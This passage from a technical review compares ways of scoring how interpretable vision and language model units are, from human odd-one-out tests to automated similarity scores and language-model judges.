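The margins are 95% confidence intervals. Directions did significantly better in all three experiments ($z = 3.12$, $4.83$ and $2.46$). Dividing each $z$ by the square root of the number of participants gives effect sizes ($r$) of 0.27, 0.42 and 0.22. By the usual conventions, the effects are fairly small in Experiments I and III and moderate in Experiment II, where directions reduced the error rate by more than a third, from 23.8% to 14.9%.

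Matching the categories seems to have made neurons harder to judge, since their score fell by 2.6 points between Experiments I and II. The score for directions rose by 1.6 points, which could easily be noise. If sorting by category had been the main reason for the directions' advantage, the gap should have shrunk, but it grew. However, Colin and colleagues checked the new trials by hand and found that the matching had only partly solved the problem.

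They also report that the advantage of directions over neurons grows in deeper layers. For directions, the correlation between a layer's depth and its units' scores was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16, both significant. For neurons it was 0.09 and 0.24, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. But this does not show that the correlations for directions and neurons differ significantly from each other. With about 80 units in each group, and treating the groups as independent, they differ by only about 1.7 standard errors in ResNet50 and 1.0 in VGG16. Directions probably become easier to interpret with depth, but the evidence that their lead over neurons grows is weaker.

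The choice of units also changed the comparison between networks. With neurons, ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equal, at 76.2% and 77.1%. With directions, ResNet50 was ahead by 85.1% to 81.5% ($z = 2.14$). Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 has more superposition, which hides its features from anyone who looks at single neurons. As evidence, they measured how closely each direction $d$ lines up with a single neuron,

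$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1},$$

where $p$ is the number of neurons in the layer, $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries' sizes and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is the vector's length. $H$ is 1 if the direction involves a single neuron and 0 if it involves all of them equally. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

A lower $H$ shows that ResNet50's directions combine more neurons, but directions can do this without superposition. In a layer with 100 neurons, for example, one direction could combine the first 50 neurons equally and another the remaining 50. Both would have an $H$ of about 0.33, lower than either network's average, but there would be no superposition because the directions are orthogonal.

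The way Colin and colleagues selected the directions also limits how far their results apply to dictionary learning in general. They tested only the most common of the ten directions for each neuron, and rarer directions might have scored lower. They also drew each direction's strongly activating images from the 2,500 photographs that most activated the matching neuron, which may have made the images more alike than if they had searched the full collection. Colin and colleagues call for tests of directions learned from a layer's full activations, which is how researchers usually train SAEs.

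### Locating and naming a feature

Colin and colleagues (2026) replaced the two-choice test with two tasks that cannot be solved by eliminating a wrong option. In one, participants had to show where a feature appears in a new photograph ("localizability"), and in the other, they had to describe it in their own words ("semanticity"). The features were SAE latents from the final layers of six vision transformers.

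Two of the transformers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many later uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text. For each of 559 photographs, Colin and colleagues selected the three latents that mattered most for classifying it. This gave about 500 to 1,300 different latents per model. They analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

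In both tasks, participants first saw a synthetic image for the latent, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps of where the latent was active in them. In the locating task, they then clicked on a new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and $p_\mu$ the share whose value is no higher than the average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

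Colin and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as chance, which is the score for clicking on a pixel of average activation. Uniformly random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels with below-average activation. If a latent is active in a small area and 80% of pixels are below average, that comes to 0.35. Random clicks therefore score lower on latents with concentrated activations than on latents with diffuse ones.

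Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways. "Plausibility" is the similarity, measured by a CLIP model, between a description and the activating parts of the photographs. Its chance level is 0.19. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Training | Locating (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
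|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size, on locating, plausibility and agreement. ViT-B also beat them on plausibility when six other image-text models replaced CLIP as the scorer. The locating result is less secure. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. Selecting latents by their importance for classification may also favour the supervised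 models, because classification is closer to their original training task.

Models whose latents were active in small, well-defined areas did better on both tasks. Across the six models, the concentration of activity correlated at 0.91 with locating scores and 0.99 with plausibility scores. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no similar relationship among individual neurons, so it may hold between models without helping to predict which units within a model are interpretable. Scores were also higher for models whose similarity measurements matched human judgements on the THINGS objects, with correlations of about 0.85. There was no such relationship for similarity in fine visual detail.

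Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. All six correlations between their three interpretability measures and performance on image classification and segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but with so few models a real trade-off could easily go undetected.

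Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the latents. They were most confident about DINOv2's latents, but they located these least accurately and agreed least about what the latents represented.

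## Replacing the observer with an image-similarity model

All of these tests mostly require the judge to notice which images look alike, so researchers have tried replacing the human observer with an image-similarity model, which costs almost nothing per trial. The first such studies automated the two-choice test, and one of them also measured coherence directly, from the similarity of a unit's top-activating images.

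### LPIPS

The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract one from the other pixel by pixel, but the result often doesn't match people's judgments of similarity. For example, blurring a photograph changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) instead compares the activations that two images produce inside an image-recognition network.

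Their measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), runs both images through the same network and records the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, it rescales the list of channel activations to length 1. It then subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, and adds up the squares. Averaging over positions and summing over layers gives the distance

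$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat y^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat y^{\,l}_{0,ij}\right) \right\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the rescaled list at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, $w_l$ holds the channel weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A small distance means that the images are similar.

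The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues took 64×64-pixel patches of photographs and distorted each one in two ways, for instance by blurring it or adding noise. Mechanical Turk workers chose the version that looked closer to the original. A small extra network predicted each choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusted the channel weights, but not the image-recognition network, to make these predictions match the workers' choices. No weight could be negative, because a larger difference in a channel should not make two patches count as closer.

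On new patches, two randomly chosen people would agree 73.9% of the time. Pixel distance matched people's choices 63.2% of the time. The network AlexNet reached 68.9% with equal weights and 69.8% with fitted ones, so most of the gain over pixels came from the network's ordinary training. Networks trained without labels did about as well as AlexNet, but one with random weights reached only 64.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a network learns to predict important structure in images, its measure of similarity becomes close to people's.

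Both versions in a trial came from the same patch, so LPIPS was never trained on comparisons between different objects. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep the images' meaning from influencing the judgements. LPIPS also subtracts activations at matching positions, so a dog's head on the left of one photograph can score as quite different from a dog's head on the right of another, at least in early layers. Both properties make LPIPS less suitable for testing a unit that responds to dogs' heads in any position.

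### The interpretability index and the simulated two-choice test

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used LPIPS to score units in two ways. Their interpretability index measures how similar a unit's top five images are to each other. If $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the top-activating images of unit $u$, with $M = 5$, then

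$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k).$$

LPIPS measures distance, so the similarity is presumably the negative of this distance, which would explain why the reported scores are negative. The 25 terms in the double sum are ten different pairs, each counted twice, and five comparisons of an image with itself. If $\bar s$ is the average similarity of the ten pairs and $s_0$ is the similarity of an image to itself, the index equals $s_0 + 4\bar s$. Klindt and colleagues call it an average, which is not quite right, but the constants are the same for every unit and do not affect rankings.

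The index involves no intruder, so it has no chance level. A value of −0.02 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the values of other units scored on the same dataset with the same similarity model.

Their second score simulates the two-choice test. For each query $x$, the simulated judge computes the similarity to all nine strongly activating references and keeps the highest value,

$$\mathrm{sim}(x, u) = \max_{k = 1, \dots, 9} \mathrm{sim}(x, x_k).$$

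The similarity model then picks the query with the higher score. A query needs to resemble only one strongly activating reference to score well. Because the model ignores the weakly activating references, it can't choose by elimination, as people sometimes do.

Klindt and colleagues compared the simulated choices with the human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected for nine networks. They measured agreement by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. In the first two of ResNet50's four main blocks of layers, the AUC reached 0.71. Agreement was weaker in the later blocks, and GoogLeNet and a ResNet50 trained with CLIP showed the same pattern. One would expect this from a measure fitted to blur and noise, because early layers mostly detect colours, edges and textures, and later layers more complex things such as parts of objects.

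They preferred the index to simulated accuracy because it takes less computation and because accuracy often reached its maximum. If the judge gets every trial right for two units, their accuracies are equal, but the index can still show which unit has the more similar images. However, they used the human data to check the simulated judge's choices in individual trials, not whether the index ranks units as people would, so the evidence for the index is more indirect.

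### Neurons compared with other directions

Because agreement with people was best in early layers, Klindt and colleagues concentrated on the first block of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They compared the block's 256 neurons with directions from five methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. The other three methods were NMF, an SAE and K-means, which sorts images into $K$ groups with similar activation patterns and treats the centre of each group as a direction.

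K-means directions had the highest index, with a mean of −0.0159. The best SAE reached −0.0188, which was better than the neurons. Varying the number of groups from 128 to 512 made little difference. K-means did equally well when Klindt and colleagues applied it separately to the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of the neurons. This fits with superposition, since neurons that look meaningless one at a time can still contribute to a coherent direction. However, the gap between neurons and K-means directions was already present in an untrained network.

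K-means also has a built-in advantage on this measure. Images near the centre of a K-means group have similar values for all 256 activations, whereas a neuron's top five images need only share a high value for one. If the tested network and the LPIPS network represent images similarly, the LPIPS distances between images near the centre of a group will also be small. K-means also assigns each image to a single group, while an SAE describes an image as a combination of several features, which is closer to what researchers want from a decomposition. A higher index for K-means is therefore not a good reason to prefer it to SAEs.

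Klindt and colleagues then added up the activations of pairs of neurons and measured how much the index improved:

$$\mathrm{Synergy}(a, b) = \mathrm{II}(a + b) - \max[\mathrm{II}(a), \mathrm{II}(b)].$$

Most pairs scored lower than the better of their two neurons, but a good fraction scored higher. Neurons with a low index could gain the most from being paired, partly because the formula subtracts the better neuron's own score.

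### Recorded brain responses

The same method works for any system that gives one number per image, including a brain. Klindt and colleagues reanalysed three sets of recordings to see whether mixed selectivity in the visual cortex might also hide coherent directions.

The first set contains responses to 447 images of faces and 932 of other objects, recorded at 449 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. K-means found groups of images such as faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters. In the simulated two-choice test, the K-means directions did better than individual sites, by a margin at least as large as in the artificial network.

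The second set contains responses from 159 neurons in a face-selective area to 2,100 greyscale faces. The researchers who recorded the responses had compared the neurons with 400 generative models that learn to separate interpretable properties of faces, and concluded that single neurons also represent such properties separately. When Klindt and colleagues repeated the comparison, K-means directions, which combine the activity of several neurons, tended to match the models' properties better than single neurons did. Single neurons may still line up with individual properties to some extent.

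The third set comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of eight people, who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. Its units are voxels, small cubes of brain tissue containing many neurons each. In the one person whose scores Klindt and colleagues report, K-means directions again beat single units in every brain area. The gain tended to be larger for colour in early visual areas and for object category in later ones. The directions also transferred better between people and between sessions. Some of this stability probably comes from averaging, because a direction that combines many voxels is less affected by the noise in any one of them.

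No people judged the images in these three analyses. The similarity model had agreed with human answers best for early network layers, whereas inferior temporal cortex processes whole objects. The brain results are therefore suggestive, but they rely on the model where its agreement with people is least certain.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) simulated the two-choice test more closely. It replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, a newer model fitted to human judgements of image similarity, and also used the weakly activating references.

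Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two queries. For each query $q$, the method averages its similarity to the nine images in each set, giving $s(q, E^+)$ and $s(q, E^-)$. The difference

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

measures how much better the query fits with the strongly activating images. The probability of the right choice is

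$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability changes with the difference. If both queries fit equally well, $p$ is 0.5. It approaches 1 as the correct query fits better than the wrong one. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. Because a narrow win earns less than a clear one, the MIS can separate units that simple accuracy would score as perfect.

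Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only one number, $\alpha$, to the human scores in the nine-network study. They chose it to match the range of scores for a random 5% of the units. For individual units, the MIS correlated with human scores at 0.80. The human scores are noisy because each comes from about 30 answers, and the highest achievable correlation, estimated by simulation, was about 0.82. For the average scores of whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

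The choice of similarity model mattered much more for units than for networks. With LPIPS or another older measure, DISTS, the correlation for units fell to between 0.5 and 0.7, while the comparison of networks barely changed. Similarly, the automatic judge of topic models agreed with people more on whole models than on individual topics.

In another test, they computed the MIS before collecting human answers. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The MIS averaged 0.99 for the high-scoring groups and about 0.6 for the low-scoring ones. The answers of 236 new participants came close to these predictions, and randomly chosen units fell between the two groups. The correlation between the MIS and the human results across the new units was 0.85, although choosing only extreme cases tends to raise a correlation.

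### Seventy million units

Scoring every unit in a network on one graphics processor takes less than an hour on average. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about the same in every model, so most of the variation between models came from their worst units. In the models with the widest spread of scores, a separate group of units scored only slightly above 0.5, meaning that the similarity model could detect almost nothing in common among their top images.

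Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The human study of nine networks found no such relationship for photographs, perhaps because nine were too few to detect it. But the MIS has the same weakness that Colin and colleagues found in the human test. Elimination can raise the score, because it rises when the wrong query resembles the weakly activating references. Some differences between models may therefore reflect how easy elimination is.

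Within models, scores started high in the first layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider convolutional and linear layers scored higher, as superposition would predict. But this correlation is based on only five groups of layers, and width may be correlated with depth.

As one ResNet-50 trained, its average MIS rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replace them with more complex ones. A similarity model that handles colours better than complex features would produce the same decline, so people would need to judge units from different stages of training to confirm that the units become harder to interpret.

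SAEs improved scores little where the original units already did well. In a GoogLeNet layer whose original units averaged 0.91, latents from two types of SAE scored about the same. In a ResNet-50 layer whose original units averaged 0.85, an SAE with ten times as many latents as the layer had units reached 0.92. Scores mostly rose as the SAE became sparser, from 0.89 with 233 active latents per input to about 0.92 with 41.

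### Later measures

The index and the MIS date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since developed similar measures for SAE latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes the MonoSemanticity score, which avoids choosing a fixed number of top images. It rescales a unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and averages the similarity $s_{nm}$ of all pairs of images, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations:

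$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. But the study reports scores of 0.9 for latents that respond only to a narrow class of images, such as koalas, and such scores are possible only when dividing by the total weight, as the formula here does.

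The study used DINOv2 to score units of CLIP. The highest-scoring original neuron in each layer reached 0.01, while the best latents of every SAE scored above 0.5. The activation weighting probably explains much of this gap. An ordinary neuron has a middling activation on most images, so its score averages over nearly the whole dataset, however similar its top images are. A latent that is zero on most images avoids this. The MonoSemanticity score therefore measures sparsity as well as coherence, so using it to compare neurons with latents is risky.

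In the study, 71 people saw the top images of two units and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 93.5% when the two units' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7%, near chance, when they differed by less than 0.1. The score can therefore distinguish clearly interpretable units from clearly uninterpretable ones, but it cannot reliably rank units with similar scores.

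*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) separately measures how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they fall into several distinct meanings. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared standard measures for vision SAEs and found at best moderate correlations between the MonoSemanticity score and the others, so a study that relies on one measure could reach a different conclusion with another.

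Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can also act as judges. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two such models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, looked at sets of four generated images for 100 SAE latents, scored how clear the common theme was, and described it in words. People and models gave the highest scores to the same image-generation method. This supports using the models to compare methods, but it doesn't show that they would agree with people about individual latents.

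### The circularity objection

LPIPS, DreamSim and DINOv2 are themselves vision networks or combinations of them, and networks trained on similar photographs may learn some of the same features, including ones that people don't recognise. If a unit responds to such a feature and the similarity model has learned it too, the model will rate the unit's images as similar, and the unit will get a high score even though people see nothing in common among the images. In the extreme case, a researcher would use a network to score its own units, and any images that the network represents similarly would count as coherent.

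Networks that classify images better do not necessarily match human similarity judgments better. Zhang and colleagues found that the two went together, with a correlation of 0.64, but this does not seem to hold for newer classifiers. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023), *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) found that the correlation can be negative. Both studies used pairs of distorted patches, so they don't show how well newer networks measure the similarity of different photographs.

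The best evidence against the objection is the human test of units selected by their MIS, in which new participants did about as well as predicted. If features that only networks recognise often had a high MIS, choosing the highest-scoring units out of thousands should have picked out many such features, and the participants should have failed on them. Circularity therefore does not seem to be a serious problem, at least for the channels of two convolutional networks.

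Klindt and colleagues found that K-means directions still did better than neurons when they measured image similarity without a network. They repeated the simulated two-choice test with two simpler measures, the difference in average colour and whether two images have the same class label. The advantage of K-means directions was largest for colour and smallest for labels.

Neither result shows that the MIS is reliable for other kinds of unit. The human scores behind it come from individual neurons and channels, but researchers now mostly want to score SAE latents. To check for circularity in scoring latents, they could ask people to judge a sample of the highest-scoring ones, or compare image-similarity models built from differently trained networks and show people the latents whose scores differ.

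The risk grows if researchers train networks to score well on the MIS, one use that Zimmermann and colleagues propose for it. Training would favour any feature that raises the score, whether or not people can recognise it. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that the resulting models could score well while remaining obscure to people, and that mistaking a high score for real transparency would be a safety risk. Such a network would need new human tests, because the existing ones only cover networks that were not optimised for the score.

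## Intruder detection in language and protein models

An image-similarity model can't score a language model's units, because the inputs that activate them are text. For these units, Paulo and Belrose returned to the odd-one-out format with intruder detection, which works like word intrusion but uses short passages instead of single words. The judge can be a person or a language model, but Paulo and Belrose accept a language model only if its scores correlate strongly with people's.

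### Why they avoid written explanations

Paulo and Belrose avoid written explanations because the resulting scores depend on the explainer as well as the latent. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe two methods that take little compute, in which a second language model scores an explanation such as "units of measurement". In detection, the scoring model uses the explanation to decide whether a text activates the latent anywhere. In fuzzing, it sees a text with some tokens (words or parts of words) highlighted and decides whether the highlights mark where the latent is active.

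The explanation depends on which texts the explaining model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on top-activating texts are often precise but don't cover the weaker activations, while those based on texts from all activation deciles can be too broad to be useful. Who writes the explanation also matters. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explanations by human interpretability researchers scored 58%, compared with 82% and 84% for two automated methods.

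Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the text collection, the random draw of activating texts, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. For detection, only 7% to 18% of the variation between random draws reflected stable differences between latents.

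Intruder detection removes the explaining model and the wording, but the researcher still has to choose a text collection and draw examples from it. Van der Ben and colleagues found that these two choices caused most of the instability in their study. They did not test intruder detection, so it isn't known how much its scores would change with a new draw. Averaging over many trials should reduce any such change, since each trial uses a fresh set of texts.

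### A trial with texts

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each SAE has about 32,000 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. Each trial uses five texts of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent and come from the same activation decile, and the fifth is an intruder that does not activate it. For a latent that responds to units of measurement, the four might mention "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat", while the intruder is about a dog out walking.

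Markers highlight the tokens on which the latent is active, so the judge doesn't have to guess which part of each passage matters. Paulo and Belrose show whole passages because many latents activate on several tokens in a text, often next to each other. They highlight random tokens in the intruder, using the average number highlighted in the activating texts, rounded down. A language model gets a few invented examples of the task, then the five texts as a numbered list, and answers with a number.

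The random highlights could reveal the intruder regardless of what the text is about. If a latent is always active on whole nouns, for instance, a highlighted comma or half-word will look odd. Random highlights also revealed the intruder in the protein study by Jedryszek and Crook, where the cue was that genuine highlights sat at the centre of each stretch. Paulo and Belrose do not report how often a judge could find the intruder from the highlight positions alone, so these positions may explain some of their judges' success.

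### People and language models as judges

The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves. Unlike a language model, a person can remember earlier trials and gradually learn what a latent responds to. To limit this, Paulo and Belrose shuffled the trials so that the same latent rarely came up several times in a row. They did not know which decile the texts came from.

Across 105 latents, Paulo and Belrose found the intruder in 64% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing. In the highest deciles, they were right 78% of the time. One third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. The July 2025 preprint reported a similar average of 65% for 56 latents. With only 10 to 20 trials per latent, the average is more reliable than the individual scores. However, it may be higher than other people would achieve, because Paulo and Belrose know the kinds of pattern SAE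 latents tend to respond to.

Accuracy was lower for weaker activations but clearly above chance even in the lowest decile. It differed by up to 20% between the highest and lowest deciles, and latents with an overall score above 80% stayed above 75% in every decile. In the vision study of nine networks, however, accuracy dropped sharply when the queries were even slightly less extreme. This may be because observers there had to match weakly activating queries to the strongest examples, whereas here the judge compares weakly activating texts with each other. The studies also differ in the type of model and unit, so this is only a guess.

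A latent can score low and still have a clear role in the model. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes a language model produce words associated with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. An odd-one-out test shows the judge only inputs, but this latent's meaning is easier to see in the model's output.

To test whether a language model could replace the human judges, Paulo and Belrose had Claude Sonnet 3.5 do 50 trials for each latent. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human ones, meaning that the two judges ranked the latents similarly. They also tested four other models:

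| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.83 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 |

The text gives 105 latents for this comparison, but the table's caption gives 56, the number in the preprint. Some entries that should be identical also differ slightly, such as 0.83 and 0.84 for people and Claude. These discrepancies don't affect the main result that the four stronger models agreed well with people and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, did not. Llama found the intruder in only 27% of trials, so its low scores mostly reflect its limits as a judge.

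As in the vision studies, noise in the human scores limits the correlation that any judge can reach. Based on a rough calculation from the spread of the human scores, the maximum is around 0.9, so there is little room to improve on 0.83. Paulo and Belrose also compared two human judges on 40 latents. The two people's scores correlated at 0.87, and Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are very uncertain because there were only three to five trials per latent.

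Claude usually gave latents lower scores than people did. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news because it suggests that language models are not finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. This is reassuring about latents in general, but individual latents with high scores could still reflect such patterns. The comparison also used models from 2024 and early 2025. More capable judges may notice regularities that people miss, so researchers who use them would need to repeat it.

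### Intruders from another activation decile

In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the same latent, but the intruder comes from a different activation decile. This shows whether a latent's meaning changes with the strength of its activation.

If a latent has a single meaning and is binary, representing only whether something is present, texts from different deciles should look alike, and the judge should pick the intruder about 20% of the time. A graded latent represents how much of something is present. If its activation tracks how angry a text is, the top decile might contain furious texts and the bottom one mildly irritated texts. Neighbouring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. The judge should also be equally good at finding one irritated text among four furious ones and one furious text among four irritated ones.

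Llama 3.1 70B judged 3,700 latents in this way, and the results fit neither description. Its accuracy was highest, at 51%, when four texts came from the highest activation decile and the intruder came from the lowest. When the four texts came from a low decile, it essentially never did better than chance. Accuracy fell to about 13% when the intruder activated the latent strongly and the other four texts activated it weakly.

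Accuracy below chance means the judge tends to prefer a particular wrong answer. One likely reason is that weakly activating texts have less in common. The strongly activating text may then be the clearest example of whatever theme the judge can detect, so one of the weaker texts looks more out of place. Human judges made the same kind of mistake in word intrusion when they picked "taxis" from a topic about legislation. The difference in similarity would also explain the asymmetry, because four strongly activating texts are similar enough for a weak one to stand out.

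Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both binary and limited to one meaning, since accuracy was far above chance for many pairs of deciles. The averages don't firmly establish that this is true of most latents. If binary latents with one meaning score 20% and all others score 100%, an average of 51% requires only 39% of latents to be in the second group. If the second group scores about 78%, a more realistic figure that matches people's accuracy with ordinary intruders in the highest deciles, it would have to include 53% of latents, which is only just a majority. Scores for individual latents would show whether the conclusion holds for most of them.

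The results also don't show what the weaker activations represent. A latent might respond strongly to one thing and weakly to several unrelated things, or its weak activations might be partly noise. A graded latent could produce the same asymmetry if small amounts of the property, such as mild irritation, are hard to recognise. Paulo and Belrose think some latents are probably graded in the ideal sense, but they found no clear evidence of any.

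An ordinary intruder trial only compares texts that activate the latent with one that doesn't, so it can't distinguish a binary latent from a graded one. Many explanation-based scores have the same limitation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes having a language model read an explanation and rank three texts by how strongly they should activate the latent. The study tested this method on 80 artificial features, using correct explanations and ones that swapped high and medium activations. The ranking method scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, while scores based only on whether a feature is active did so for at most 22.

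### A cheaper score from text embeddings

Intruder detection needs a capable language model and many trials per latent. Jedryszek and Crook paid $28.76 for 5,640 trials on 141 latents, or about 20 cents per latent. At that price, testing an SAE with 131,000 latents, a size Paulo and Belrose used, would cost about $27,000.

As a cheaper alternative, Paulo and Belrose propose example embedding scoring. An embedding model does for whole texts what a word embedding does for single words. The method adapts the two-choice test, much as the Machine Interpretability Score does for images. It uses a set of texts that activate the latent, a set that does not, and one new text of each kind, the queries. If $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ are the embeddings of the $N$ texts in each set, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ those of the queries, then

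$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i} \cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \sum_{i} \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\right),$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i} \cos(q^-, e_i^-) - \sum_{i} \cos(q^-, e_i^+)\right),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Each $\Delta$ measures how much closer a query is to its own set than to the other. If the activating query has an average similarity of 0.60 to the activating texts and 0.45 to the others, $\Delta_+$ is 0.15. From these differences over many sets of texts, Paulo and Belrose compute an AUC for each latent.

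In the preprint, scores from a standard embedding model with 22 million parameters correlated with human intruder scores at only 0.48. The preprint suggests that the model may not have processed the highlight markers correctly and therefore compared whole passages instead of the tokens on which the latent was active. For example, a latent might be active on commas after a place name. Its activating texts could be about anything, so their embeddings would have little in common, even though a person would see the pattern at once from the highlights.

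For the version published at ICLR in 2026, they trained a larger embedding model, with 400 million parameters, on a similar task. The training texts came from about 300 latents of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. Training made the embeddings of texts that activate the same latent more similar to each other than to those of the other texts. This raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.78. The paper's conclusion still states that the embedding score agrees with people less well than a language model does, but that is now true only without this training.

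| Score | Correlation with human intruder scores | Correlation with language-model intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, without extra training | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Embedding, with extra training | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 | – |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Detection | 0.48 | 0.56 |

With about 105 latents, the differences between 0.75, 0.77 and 0.78 are well within sampling error. The language model's 0.75 is close to Llama 3.1 70B's figure in the earlier comparison and lower than Claude's 0.83, so a stronger judge might have scored the highest of the three.

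Fuzzing, which relies on written explanations, agreed with the human judges about as well as a language model doing the judges' task did. Avoiding explanations therefore did not clearly make the scores more accurate for these latents. A better argument for intruder detection is that it leaves fewer choices to the researcher. Fuzzing's correlation of 0.77 here is also hard to reconcile with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that it is unreliable, because a score that changes a lot between repetitions can't correlate that strongly with anything. Fuzzing must have been more stable in Paulo and Belrose's setup, where each latent had 100 trials.

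Detection probably agreed less well because it ignores which tokens activate the latent. Its scoring model judges only whether a whole text fits the explanation, whereas the human judges in the intruder test and the model in fuzzing saw highlighted tokens.

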